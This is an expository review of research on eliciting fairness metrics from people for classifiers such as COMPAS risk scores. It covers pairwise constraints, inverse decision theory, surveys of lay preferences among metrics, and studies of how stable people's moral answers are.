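Jung and colleagues tested a simpler version with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, without learning who had reoffended, and said whether the two should receive equal treatment. The answers produced 1,432 constraints, or about 33 per student.

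These constraints reduced accuracy by widely different amounts from student to student. Some students' constraints allowed large gains in fairness for a slight increase in error, while others' allowed no better trade-off than mixing the most accurate model with random predictions. Setting more constraints generally led to more error, but the number of constraints explained only part of the variation. Among students who set about 16, the error rate at a margin of 0.3 differed by nearly 8 percentage points.

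When the researchers combined everyone's constraints, the most accurate model violated about a quarter of them. The conflict is larger than it sounds, because a model that flags half of all defendants would treat only about half of random pairs differently. The students had no personal stake in the outcome, and Jung and colleagues caution against using the results to change COMPAS. The participants in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) did have a stake, and they too disagreed about comparisons between individuals.

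An even less demanding approach asks people only to object. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who can recognize unfair treatment but can't define it. In each round, an algorithm chooses among several people, and the regulator points out any pair whose chances differed too much. If the regulator's judgments follow a certain kind of distance between people, the number of serious violations has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the system runs. The limit grows with the square of the number of people per round times the square of the number of features. For five people and ten features, that product is 2,500, before a further logarithmic factor. Each violation means someone was treated unfairly, so this approach suits low-stakes decisions that a system makes very often.

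### How different two scores may be

Judging two people to be similar does not determine how far apart their scores may be. Shah asked about similarity and this tolerance separately, in two studies based on the COMPAS data.

For the similarity study, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles gave age, sex, the charge and criminal history but not race, though the task heading identified the population. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for black defendants and 0.51 for white defendants (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For each population, Shah then fitted a distance to the majority's answers. Two defendants count as similar if they are within a distance of 1.

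The tolerance study recruited 30 black and 30 white respondents, who each judged 200 pairs of similar defendants. For each pair, they saw two risk scores and said whether the difference was acceptable. Black respondents accepted 42% of the differences and white respondents 50%. The median black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a difference of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 6.3 points for the median white respondent.

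Black respondents appear to have been stricter, but the evidence is weak. When Shah calculated each person's tolerance by a different method, the interval for the difference between the two medians included zero (−3.5 to 7.5 points). Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because black respondents judged black defendants and white respondents judged white defendants. The two groups of respondents might have had different standards, or the pairs they judged might have looked different.

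A model can also easily satisfy the tolerances without helping anybody. Shah trained a model with a loose tolerance of 10 points, and it violated the elicited tolerances for 22% of similar pairs. Retraining with the elicited tolerances lowered this to 3.4% and reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. But Shah could also remove every observed violation in the original model by moving all its scores nine-tenths of the way towards 50%. Scores of 35% and 65%, for example, become 48.5% and 51.5%, which are only 3 points apart. A court that detained everyone above 50% would still detain the same people, although the scores are less informative and measures of the quality of the probabilities get worse. A limit on differences in scores is therefore little evidence of fairness unless we know how the court uses the scores.

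Most of Shah's paper is about how much scores have to change when the standard changes, measured by the largest change to any one person's score. For example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under an old standard that allows neighbouring scores to differ by at most 1/3. A new standard lowers that limit to 1/6 for the first two people and for the last two.

Meeting the new standard alone requires moving each score by 1/12, but this widens the gap between the second and third person to 1/2, which breaks the old standard. Meeting both requires a change of 1/6. If it isn't yet clear whether the new standard will protect the two outer pairs or the middle pair, scores that are safe in either case require a change of 1/4, three times the change needed for the new standard alone.

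In the worst case, keeping the old standard multiplies the cost by half the number of people, rounded down, and preparing for every possible new standard multiplies it by the number of people minus one. Even then, no score has to move by more than 1/2. If every tolerance is at least 3.9 points, the multipliers can't exceed 13 and 25, respectively, however many people there are. So it can help to ask a community which pairs it wants to protect before changing any scores, even if its exact tolerances remain uncertain.

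### Working backwards from decisions

Both kinds of judgment about individuals require someone to answer new questions. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2019) points out that using judgments people have already made may be easier. Hospitals, courts and banks keep records of thousands of decisions, and those decisions reflect some view of which errors are worse.

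Inverse decision theory infers that view by finding the costs that would make the decisions sensible. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. As with a₀ in metric elicitation, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An analyst can therefore estimate each past patient's probability and find the level above which the doctor treated. If the doctor treated everyone above 22% and nobody below 18%, c is between 0.18 and 0.22, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 3.5 and 4.6 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

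Only uncertain cases provide this information. Any doctor would treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't, however they weigh the two errors. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is clear, no number of decisions can reveal c. The most informative cases are those whose probability is close to c, where doctors with different values would decide differently.

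To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to observe

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases close to c are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are only a tenth as common, it takes 738. Metric elicitation needs about 20 questions for similar precision because it can choose which cases to ask about.

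An advantage of past decisions is that they had real consequences. Laidlaw and Russell argue that people may find the comparisons in metric elicitation hard to judge in the abstract, so their answers could be misleading.

The method relies on strong assumptions. The analyst has to know the true probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rarely possible. For example, a bank can see from its records whether accepted applicants repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. The doctor also has to apply the threshold without random mistakes. The doctor may ignore some of the evidence, for example by considering only blood pressure and heart rate. The method still works with the same number of decisions if the analyst knows what the doctor ignored. If the analyst doesn't know, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

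The method can also compare groups. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for, say, patients with and without insurance. If the values differ, the doctor requires stronger evidence to treat one group than the other, which may be discrimination.

A decision-maker may also use separate cutoffs to narrow a gap between groups. A lender who requires an 80% chance of repayment from one group and 70% from another might be favouring the second group for no good reason, or might be trying to equalize true positive rates. The decisions would be identical in either case. Inverse decision theory, in this form, has no weights for gaps between groups, so its estimate in both cases would be that the lender's error costs differ between the two groups.

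### Beating past decisions

Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, look for a classifier that does at least as well on every measure as each of several sets of past decisions. Anyone who cares only about those measures should accept such a classifier whatever their weights, so nobody has to estimate weights or choose a point on the Pareto frontier.

During training, the method penalizes the classifier whenever it fails to beat a set of decisions on some measure by a sufficient margin. The final score is the share of sets that the classifier matches or beats on every measure. The four measures in the experiments were the error rate and the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (extended to cover negative predictions).

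The classifier beat 96% to 100% of the reference sets on census income and COMPAS data. A method by Hsu and colleagues, which trades off the same three fairness criteria, beat 0% to 42%. However, Memarrast and colleagues generated the reference decisions with existing fairness algorithms rather than collecting them from people. They made 50 sets for each experiment, in some cases after randomly changing 20% of the labels and group memberships. On the unaltered COMPAS data, two simpler methods also beat every set, and one of them had a lower error rate than the new classifier (34.6% against 36.7%).

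Beating past decisions is a reasonable goal if the people who made them were careless or inconsistent, because there is room to improve on every measure. It offers little guidance if the decisions were already close to the frontier, where improving one measure means worsening another. Memarrast and colleagues accept that if someone can state or elicit the right trade-off, a classifier designed for it should do better than their own.

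### If the past decisions were biased

Methods that learn from past decisions have a basic problem when used to measure bias, because the decisions may contain that bias. Suppose a court detains black defendants whose risk of reoffending is above 30% and white defendants whose risk is above 50%. Inverse decision theory would imply that the court considers a wrongful detention 0.43 times as bad as a wrongful release for black defendants, and equally bad for white defendants. An auditor who used those values as the metric would rate the court's decisions as the best possible, because the method fits the values to those decisions.

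An auditor could instead treat the difference between 30% and 50% as evidence of discrimination, as Laidlaw and Russell suggest. This is more useful, but it relies on unbiased records of outcomes. Suppose the police arrest black people more readily, so that black defendants with a 30% chance of reoffending have a recorded risk of 40%. A court that applied a 40% threshold to everyone's recorded risk would appear even-handed but would detain black defendants at a lower actual risk than white defendants.

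Aiming to beat past decisions reduces the harm from their biases but doesn't remove it. If a bank's past decisions had a gap of 30 percentage points in true positive rates between groups, a classifier with a gap of 25 points would count as an improvement. Memarrast and colleagues say that their method assumes the past decisions were well-intentioned, and that if they weren't, the method could succeed on every measure and still not be fair enough.

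Asking people new questions can also produce biased answers, but it lets them express a standard that their institution has never met, which a record of its decisions can't show.

The table compares these methods with metric elicitation. The numbers of answers are for the examples above, except for metric elicitation, where they are for two classes and two groups.

| Method | Question | What it recovers | Number of answers | Main weakness |
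|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric elicitation | Which of two classifiers is better? | Error weights, gap weights and λ | About 65 to 550 | Some classifiers are unrealistic, and the formula is fixed in advance |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | How many times as important is one criterion as another? | Weights on named criteria | 3 for three criteria | People find ratios hard to state |
| Learning a distance | Is A more similar to B or to C? | A distance between individuals | About 10,000 for 1,000 people and one reference | Needs a consistent, fair-minded arbiter |
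| Pairwise constraints | Should A and B receive the same treatment? | Limits on differences in treatment | 50 per person | People disagree, and some constraints cost much accuracy |
| Similarity and tolerance | Are A and B similar, and is this difference in scores acceptable? | Protected pairs and the largest acceptable difference | 500 pairs per population, then 200 per respondent | Less informative scores can satisfy the limits |
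| Inverse decision theory | None | Error costs, overall or by group | 74 or more past decisions | Treats past bias as a preference |
| Beating past decisions | None | A classifier, but no weights | 50 sets of past decisions | Biased decisions set a low standard |

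## What people have chosen when asked about fairness metrics

Studies differ widely on which fairness metric people favour. In *I think this is fair*, lay people assessed a credit-rating system, and none chose demographic parity. In a 2019 experiment on crime prediction, demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants. Other studies have found most support for equalized odds, or for accuracy over equality. People do disagree about fairness, but the researchers also asked quite different questions.

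### When people learn about the metrics first

The 26 participants in *I think this is fair* worked with the German Credit data in sessions of nearly two hours. Each person first picked the features that mattered to them for fairness, such as gender, age or having a telephone. They then chose a metric for each feature from a list of eight, or described one of their own. The screen explained every metric in plain language and showed how the credit model scored on it. These were the 128 choices:

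| Metric | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A custom metric | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates or equal precision | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Counterfactual fairness, as the study used the term, requires a person's result to stay the same if only one feature about them changes. A model that rejects a 24-year-old but would accept the same applicant at 40 violates this requirement. Participants often chose this metric for age and for having a telephone, because they thought these should not affect the result. Consistency requires similar applicants to get similar results. Most custom metrics combined existing ones, for instance equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness.

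At most 33 of the 128 choices, or about a quarter, are metrics that compare groups by their error rates, as Ψ does. Some of the custom metrics include a gap in error rates, but Ψ could not represent the rest of what those participants wanted.

Participants also set strict limits on how much unfairness they would accept. For equalized odds between foreign and other workers, the average limit was 3.2%, compared with the 10% or 20% that developers and regulators often allow. A limit differs from a weight because someone with a limit of 3 points accepts a gap of 2 but objects to a gap of 4, whereas a linear penalty makes the larger gap twice as bad.

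The counts give more weight to people who picked many features, since one participant picked a single feature and another picked eleven. The sample was also small, and most participants were young. The researchers recruited 30 people but left out four who thought a bank is fair if it judges everyone on their ability to repay. Those four therefore cared about which features the model uses, not how its results differ between groups.

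Interviews from 2021 gave a different result. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* reports interviews with four parents and eight social workers or social work students about a tool that predicts which children are at high risk of maltreatment. For each of five attributes, including the family's race and the child's age, the interviewers asked whether a fair algorithm must satisfy each of three criteria. Participants said yes 67% of the time for equalized odds, 43% for demographic parity, and 42% for unawareness, which means not using the attribute.

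These figures add up to more than 100% because participants could endorse several criteria, including pairs that conflict when base rates differ. Many who endorsed equalized odds also said they would accept unequal accuracy between groups rather than lower overall accuracy. Their answers therefore show which gaps they disliked but give very little information about the trade-off weight λ.

For every attribute, eight participants supported equalized odds and four did not. Support for demographic parity ranged from three participants for the child's age to seven for the child's gender. One participant pointed out that a child too young to talk is in more danger. Someone who believes this has little reason to want equal shares of infants and adolescents rated high-risk. Several others called demographic parity a good goal but said an algorithm can be fair without it.

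### When a program infers the metric from people's answers

The experiment that favoured demographic parity, reported in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), inferred each participant's metric from their judgements instead of asking them to choose one. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, gender and true outcome, and two algorithms' predictions about them. The participant said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why. After at most 20 questions, a program identified which of four metrics best fitted the answers. The experiment covered two scenarios, crime and skin cancer, with 100 online workers in each.

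The program starts by giving each metric a probability of 25%. After each answer it updates them with Bayes' rule, where h is one of the metrics and the sum covers all four:

P(h | answer) = P(answer | h) × P(h) / Σ P(answer | h′) × P(h′)

To use the rule, the program needs to know how likely each answer is from a person who follows a given metric. Srivastava and colleagues measured how unequal the groups are under each metric with an inequality index ℰ, which is zero when all groups have the same rate. They then assumed that a follower of that metric calls algorithm 1 more discriminatory with probability

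e^ℰ₁ / (e^ℰ₁ + e^ℰ₂)

Suppose there are two groups, and algorithm 1 predicts that 80% of one and 20% of the other will reoffend, while algorithm 2 predicts equal shares. For demographic parity, the index is 0.18 for algorithm 1 and 0 for algorithm 2, so the formula gives a 54% probability that a person who uses this metric will answer "algorithm 1". The model thus assumes that people answer largely at random. If the other three metrics show no difference between the algorithms, each gives both answers a probability of 50%, and an answer of "algorithm 1" raises the probability of demographic parity from 25% to only 26.6%. If the other three instead give "algorithm 2" a probability of 54%, the same answer raises it to 28.5%.

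The program therefore chooses questions to which the metrics give different answers. It adds up the squares of the probabilities assigned to the four metrics, which gives 0.25 when all are equal and 1 when one metric is certain. For each of 9,262 possible questions, it calculates how much an answer would raise this sum on average, and it asks the question with the largest expected rise. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way could identify a person's metric, whereas random questions took at least 600.

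The table shows the share of participants for whom one metric ended with a probability above 80%:

| Metric | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates (equivalent to equal precision) | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues expected most people to favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime, and equal accuracy for cancer, but they concluded that demographic parity best captures how people see fairness.

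The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, partly because demographic parity is the easiest of the four metrics to check by eye. A participant only has to count the predictions in each group, without considering whether the predictions were right. One participant's reason was that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". To make the other metrics easier to use, the researchers tried a second interface that calculated all four and listed the results. With this interface, demographic parity matched the choices of 17 of the 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario.

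Another version of the study left out demographic parity and added other error-based metrics. Most participants then could not be confidently matched to any metric, and their answers did not reveal a second choice, if they had one. A procedure that reported only the best fit would still have assigned each of them a metric.

The two algorithms in each question were equally accurate, so nobody had to accept more errors to get equal predictions. A person could have chosen exactly as demographic parity predicts and still have a λ close to zero.

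### Accuracy against equality

In the newest large study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) did make people choose between accuracy and equality. They surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions on prison sentences, medical insurance, mortgages or job applications. Each participant saw one scenario and one of two sets of trade-offs. One set traded fairness against accuracy, with four options ranging from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that doesn't favour brunettes but is highly incorrect.

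| Scenario | Strong bias, otherwise correct | Moderate bias, slightly incorrect | Either of the two less biased, less accurate options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Insurance | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Mortgage | 43% | 32% | 25% |
| Job | 37% | 31% | 32% |

Significantly more than half of people chose strong bias with no other inaccuracy in the prison, insurance and mortgage scenarios, but not in the job scenario.

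The wording probably explains much of this. Few people associate hair colour with serious discrimination, so a bias towards brunettes may seem odd rather than unjust. Bosri and colleagues chose the word "favoring" because they thought a more negative word would push people towards the socially acceptable answer, and they acknowledge that other wording might change the results. They also removed the neutral option after a pilot. The only unbiased system was "highly incorrect", which in the prison scenario would mean wrong predictions about whether people will reoffend.

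The results look different if we group together everyone who didn't choose strong bias. These participants, 55% to 63% of the total depending on the scenario, accepted at least a slightly incorrect system in return for less bias. That is closer to the results of *From Awareness to Action* (2026), a survey of public-health researchers in which 84% would accept some loss of accuracy for fairness, another 6% a significant loss, and 10% none. The two groups of respondents were very different, but part of the apparent conflict comes from counting a small sacrifice of accuracy as favoring fairness in one survey and accuracy in the other.

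The participants in Bosri and colleagues' study who chose between fairness and accuracy also weighed fairness against privacy. In the prison scenario, 73% preferred less bias even if an employee could then estimate how many women were in the training data. In the mortgage scenario, 57% preferred to keep that information private and accept more bias. So people who gave up fairness for accuracy could still put it ahead of privacy. The formula for Ψ requires fairness and accuracy to be separate, but participants often described an unfair result as an inaccurate one in their comments, so they may not have treated the two as separate things to trade.

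None of these answers can be turned into a value of λ, because "moderately" and "slightly" have no agreed size. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) used measurable quantities in a design much closer to metric elicitation. About 9,000 Americans chose between paired profiles of decision-makers for bail and for bank loans. Each profile listed the rate of crime or default, the false positive rates for white people and for minorities, and whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm.

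The gap between the two false positive rates affected people's choices, but it was not a high priority for them. The weights were much the same for bail and loans, and for humans and algorithms. This is better evidence than the brunette question that most people's λ is fairly low. The result is an average, however, and could hide a minority who care most about the gap.

The stakes matter as well. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered three medical algorithms:

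| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

More people put accuracy first when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. Accuracy also mattered more for decisions about jail time than about the amount of bail. But algorithm 3 is worse than algorithm 1 for both women and men, so a person can reject it and still care a lot about women's results. Algorithm 2 is a better test of how much people care about those results, because it is one point more accurate than algorithm 1 for women and seven points less accurate for men.

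### When people judge how to divide a loan

People may prefer an idea of fairness that does not concern error rates at all. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments from 2018 in which a loan officer had $50,000 to divide between two applicants. Participants rated three decisions: give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

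The 200 participants in the first experiment were told nothing about race. They rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one at every pair of repayment rates. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not when the rates were much further apart. Participants may have rated the proportional split higher partly because it was a compromise between the other two options. A yes-or-no classifier cannot make such a split, because it has to accept or reject each applicant.

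The second experiment, with 1,800 new participants, added the applicants' race. The proportional split again did best overall. When the applicants' repayment rates were 70% and 40%, people rated an equal split as fairer than giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, but only when that applicant was white. They were apparently more willing to depart from repayment rates when this helped a black applicant, and Saxena and colleagues take the results as support for affirmative action. Ψ can't represent a preference about which group benefits.

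### Why the results differ

Comparing separate studies can only suggest explanations, because the studies differ in many ways at once. Experiments that change only one thing are more convincing.

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied what participants knew about the groups. The 85 participants, most with some knowledge of machine learning, rated the fairness of systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

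Participants gave higher ratings to systems that treated the races equally when the separate models were equally accurate or when their accuracy was not shown. When participants saw a 10-point difference between the models' accuracies, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept that difference. Its lead over the system with 83% for both races was statistically significant, but its lead over the system with 88% for both was less certain. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point and took a difference between them as a sign that the task was harder for one group.

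When the group with better results had 3 or 20 times as much training data, the ratings of the three systems no longer differed significantly. This may be because people more readily excuse a gap caused by the difficulty of the task than one caused by how a developer collected the data. The study kept only 85 of the 380 people who started it, mainly because many didn't finish, so the result applies best to patient and fairly technical respondents.

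The questions people consider beforehand can also change their choice. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) ran an experiment about an employment agency that offers job coaching. All participants saw how often the agency's predictions were right for black and white job seekers, and chose the metric they thought suited the case best. One group first had to think about how much each job seeker would gain and who deserved a place, given that coaching is wasted on someone who won't find a job. This group chose different metrics from the group without such guidance.

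In that example, the gap between white and black job seekers was 5 points in accuracy, 9 points in the true positive rate and 21 points in the share who received coaching, which is what demographic parity compares. A person steered towards accuracy would therefore find the agency nearly fair, unlike a person steered towards demographic parity.

Two studies of crime prediction may disagree because they asked people in different ways. According to Kandul and colleagues, a slim majority in a 2020 study by Harrison and colleagues preferred equal false positive rates to demographic parity or equal accuracy in bail decisions. That study presented the trade-offs between metrics explicitly, whereas Srivastava and colleagues inferred the metric from judgments about ten people at a time. Their participants would have had to work out false positive rates from coloured figures, which is much harder than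 reading them off.

People can only choose among the metrics a study offers. The 2019 experiment didn't include counterfactual fairness or conditional statistical parity, which together account for 49 of the choices in *I think this is fair*. Some people matched to demographic parity in 2019 might have preferred one of these. The wording of the questions also differs. "Which algorithm is more discriminatory?" leads people to focus on how an algorithm treats groups, while asking which system a hospital should use also leads them to consider how well it works.

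Many people also find the metrics hard to understand. *Understanding Fairness Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a survey in which members of the public chose among common metrics for several healthcare scenarios. Their understanding of fairness was poor, and their choices depended heavily on the scenario. Even in *I think this is fair*, where sessions were long and a researcher was on hand, nine of the 26 participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand.

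The domain explains less of people's choices than one might expect. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, asked each of 213 Americans to compare models for one of three tasks: predicting who needs intensive care, recognizing the faces of medical staff, or detecting fraudulent rent payments. For intensive care, one model was wrong about 35% of the patients it selected among both white and non-white patients, but it selected 41% of one group and 65% of the other. The other model selected 53% of each group but was wrong about 24% of the white patients and 45% of the non-white patients it selected.

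Across all participants, preferences between models like these did not differ significantly from task to task, but they did among white participants and among people who thought they would have an advantage if such a system judged them. White and non-white participants often leaned towards opposite models. Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant differences by race, gender or politics, though only 12% of their participants were African-American.

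### Consequences for metric elicitation

Some of these answers don't fit Ψ whatever its weights. In the cancer example, one system is 88% accurate for both races, and the other is 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B. The first makes fewer errors for race B, the same number for race A, and has no accuracy gap, so any metric that penalizes only errors and accuracy gaps must rank it higher. Someone who prefers the second system is responding to something else, such as whether the gap seems justified. Fitting Ψ to this answer anyway could suggest that the person dislikes accuracy or likes inequality.

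The gap weights therefore also depend on what people see on the screen. The queries in Hiranandani and colleagues' 2020 method show only the error rates of two classifiers, not why the groups might differ. If people respond as they did in Tong and colleagues' experiment, the procedure will tend to return larger gap weights than it would if they also knew that prediction was harder for one group. It is unclear which set of weights, if either, reflects the person's real preferences, because extra information can correct a false assumption but can also make an existing inequality look natural.

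Haider and colleagues expected people to want equality in whichever error they considered more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants rated the harm to a patient at 1.89 for wrongly denying intensive care and 1.06 for wrongly giving it. But these ratings had almost no relation to which model they preferred, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.06 across all participants. This supports the way Ψ is built, because a developer can't work out the gap weights from the error weights and has to elicit both, as the 2020 method does.

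Metric elicitation can require many queries when people care about several features. Participants in *I think this is fair* selected six features on average. Combining only three features with two values each, such as gender, age under or over 25, and foreign worker status, creates eight groups and 28 pairs of groups. By the 2020 paper's formula, eliciting all the weights for a yes-or-no classifier with these eight groups would take about 9,700 queries at a tolerance of 0.001. Treating each feature separately could reduce the number of queries, but the method would still use the same kind of metric for every feature, which most participants didn't want.

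A developer could partly address this by asking people what kind of unfairness concerns them before eliciting any weights. People who choose equalized odds could then use the 2020 method, while those who choose counterfactual fairness would need a different one. This first step would have its own menu and wording, so it would only reduce the problem.

The developer could also elicit the weights in more than one way, for example with and without showing each group's base rate. In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues are studying the related question of whether the design of the process alters what people consider fair. Their tool lets people set risk thresholds and see how the fairness metrics change. If a person's λ is 0.2 in one format and 0.5 in another, asking more questions in either format will make its estimate more precise but won't show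 which estimate the developer should use.

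## Whether the answers are reliable enough to define a metric

Ali and colleagues ran the first trial of metric elicitation with people, on ten graduates aged 25 to 28, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning. Over a video call, each person first learned to read confusion matrices drawn as flow charts and bar charts. The program then ran the binary search to elicit a metric for a breast cancer classifier. Afterwards, each person answered 15 more questions about random pairs of classifiers, without being told that the search had ended. These questions tested whether the elicited metric predicted the person's answers.

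| Weight on true negatives (a₀) | Cost of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm | People | Test answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7.0 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

Every subject treated a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, and the metrics predicted 91% of the test answers on average. But the ratios are less exact than they look, especially the largest. The search stops at an interval about 0.03 wide, so a weight of 0.031 could be anything from 0.016 to 0.047, which gives a ratio between 20 and 63 even if every answer was right. None of the subjects could state the ratio with full confidence, so they could not supply a figure to check this against.

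The 91% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier worked example, patients' risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a person with an a₀ of 0.141 in that example, a rule that always picks the classifier with fewer missed cancers would match the person's metric on 96% of random pairs of thresholds, without any elicited weight. Two metrics with ratios of 31 and 6.1 would also agree on 96% of pairs. The breast cancer data have a different spread of risks, so the exact figures don't apply to them, but a metric whose ratio is wrong by a factor of five can still score highly on a test of random pairs.

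The trial also didn't ask anyone the same question again on another day, so we don't know whether someone with a ratio of 7 would get 7 a second time. The interviewers asked the subjects, who weren't doctors, which system they would want their doctor to use, so the subjects answered more as patients. Several wanted to see true positive rates and a description of how each error would affect the patient, either of which might have changed their choices. Hiranandani calls the study preliminary, but also describes all of the thesis's elicitation methods as robust to noisy answers and therefore useful in practice.

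### Later trials that include fairness

The trial had no groups, so it had no fairness term. No published study appears to have asked people the fairness queries from the 2020 method. Bhateja and colleagues used simulated oracles. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) also used them in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, where they elicit how willing a user is to accept several possible classes instead of a single prediction. They name tests with real users as the obvious next step.

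The closest study of classifiers is *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025). Yokota and Nakao asked 837 American online workers twenty questions each, and every question was a choice between two made-up job-matching models. Each question listed ten applicants with their race, expertise, whether an employer had hired them, and the two models' predictions. From each person's choices, Yokota and Nakao estimated four weights for performance measures, such as accuracy and precision, and three for fairness measures. The fairness measures were the ratio of selection rates between black and white applicants, the ratio of true positive rates, and how often the model picked applicants with high expertise.

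Twenty answers are very few for estimating seven weights. They can distinguish about a million cases, but setting each weight to one of just eight levels gives about two million combinations. Some of the measures are also correlated, so Yokota and Nakao found it difficult to tell whether a person cared about the true positive rate itself or about its ratio between the groups. The estimates used all twenty answers, which left none to test them. No question was repeated, so the study could not check whether a person would answer the same question the same way twice.

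In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested whether their fitted weights predicted new answers, though for transplant policies rather than classifiers. Each question compared two policies by six outcomes, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list, and transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups of patients. The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions on average, then ten more as a test. The weights predicted 76% of the test answers, or 80% excluding those where people said the policies were too close to call.

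The figure rises to 91% if an answer counts as correct whenever the metric disagrees with it by no more than 0.1. That standard is generous because it ignores mistakes on close calls, which carry the most information about the weights. The results also exclude people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions, so the remaining participants were probably more patient than most. The two equity terms measure how well disadvantaged patients do, not the gap between them and everyone else, so the study provides little evidence about gap weights.

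### How often people change their answers

The best evidence on whether people repeat their answers comes from a different task. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognize. The paper's two studies recruited 30 and 82 people, of whom 19 and 52 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

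In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three that divided people. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs at about 10–18% across both studies. These rates are based on departures from each person's usual answer, so two random answers from the same person would differ more often, roughly one time in five in the larger study. All but five of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

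People changed their minds more often when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues measured closeness by estimating how much weight each person gave to each feature, then using those weights to score both patients and comparing the scores. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes, since one pair differed in all five features and still got the same answer 99% of the time. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair.

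They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only about six percentage points more than models of two different people (73–75%). Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models fitted to answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed on just 88% of pairs. The remaining gap of about eight points suggests that people changed how they decided.

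A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three kidney-allocation sessions. They changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated questions, depending on the pair. For about 150 of them, both the answers and the models fitted to those answers were unstable. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on this group's held-out answers than on the most stable group's. In most tests, its predictions also got worse as more time passed since the answers it was trained on.

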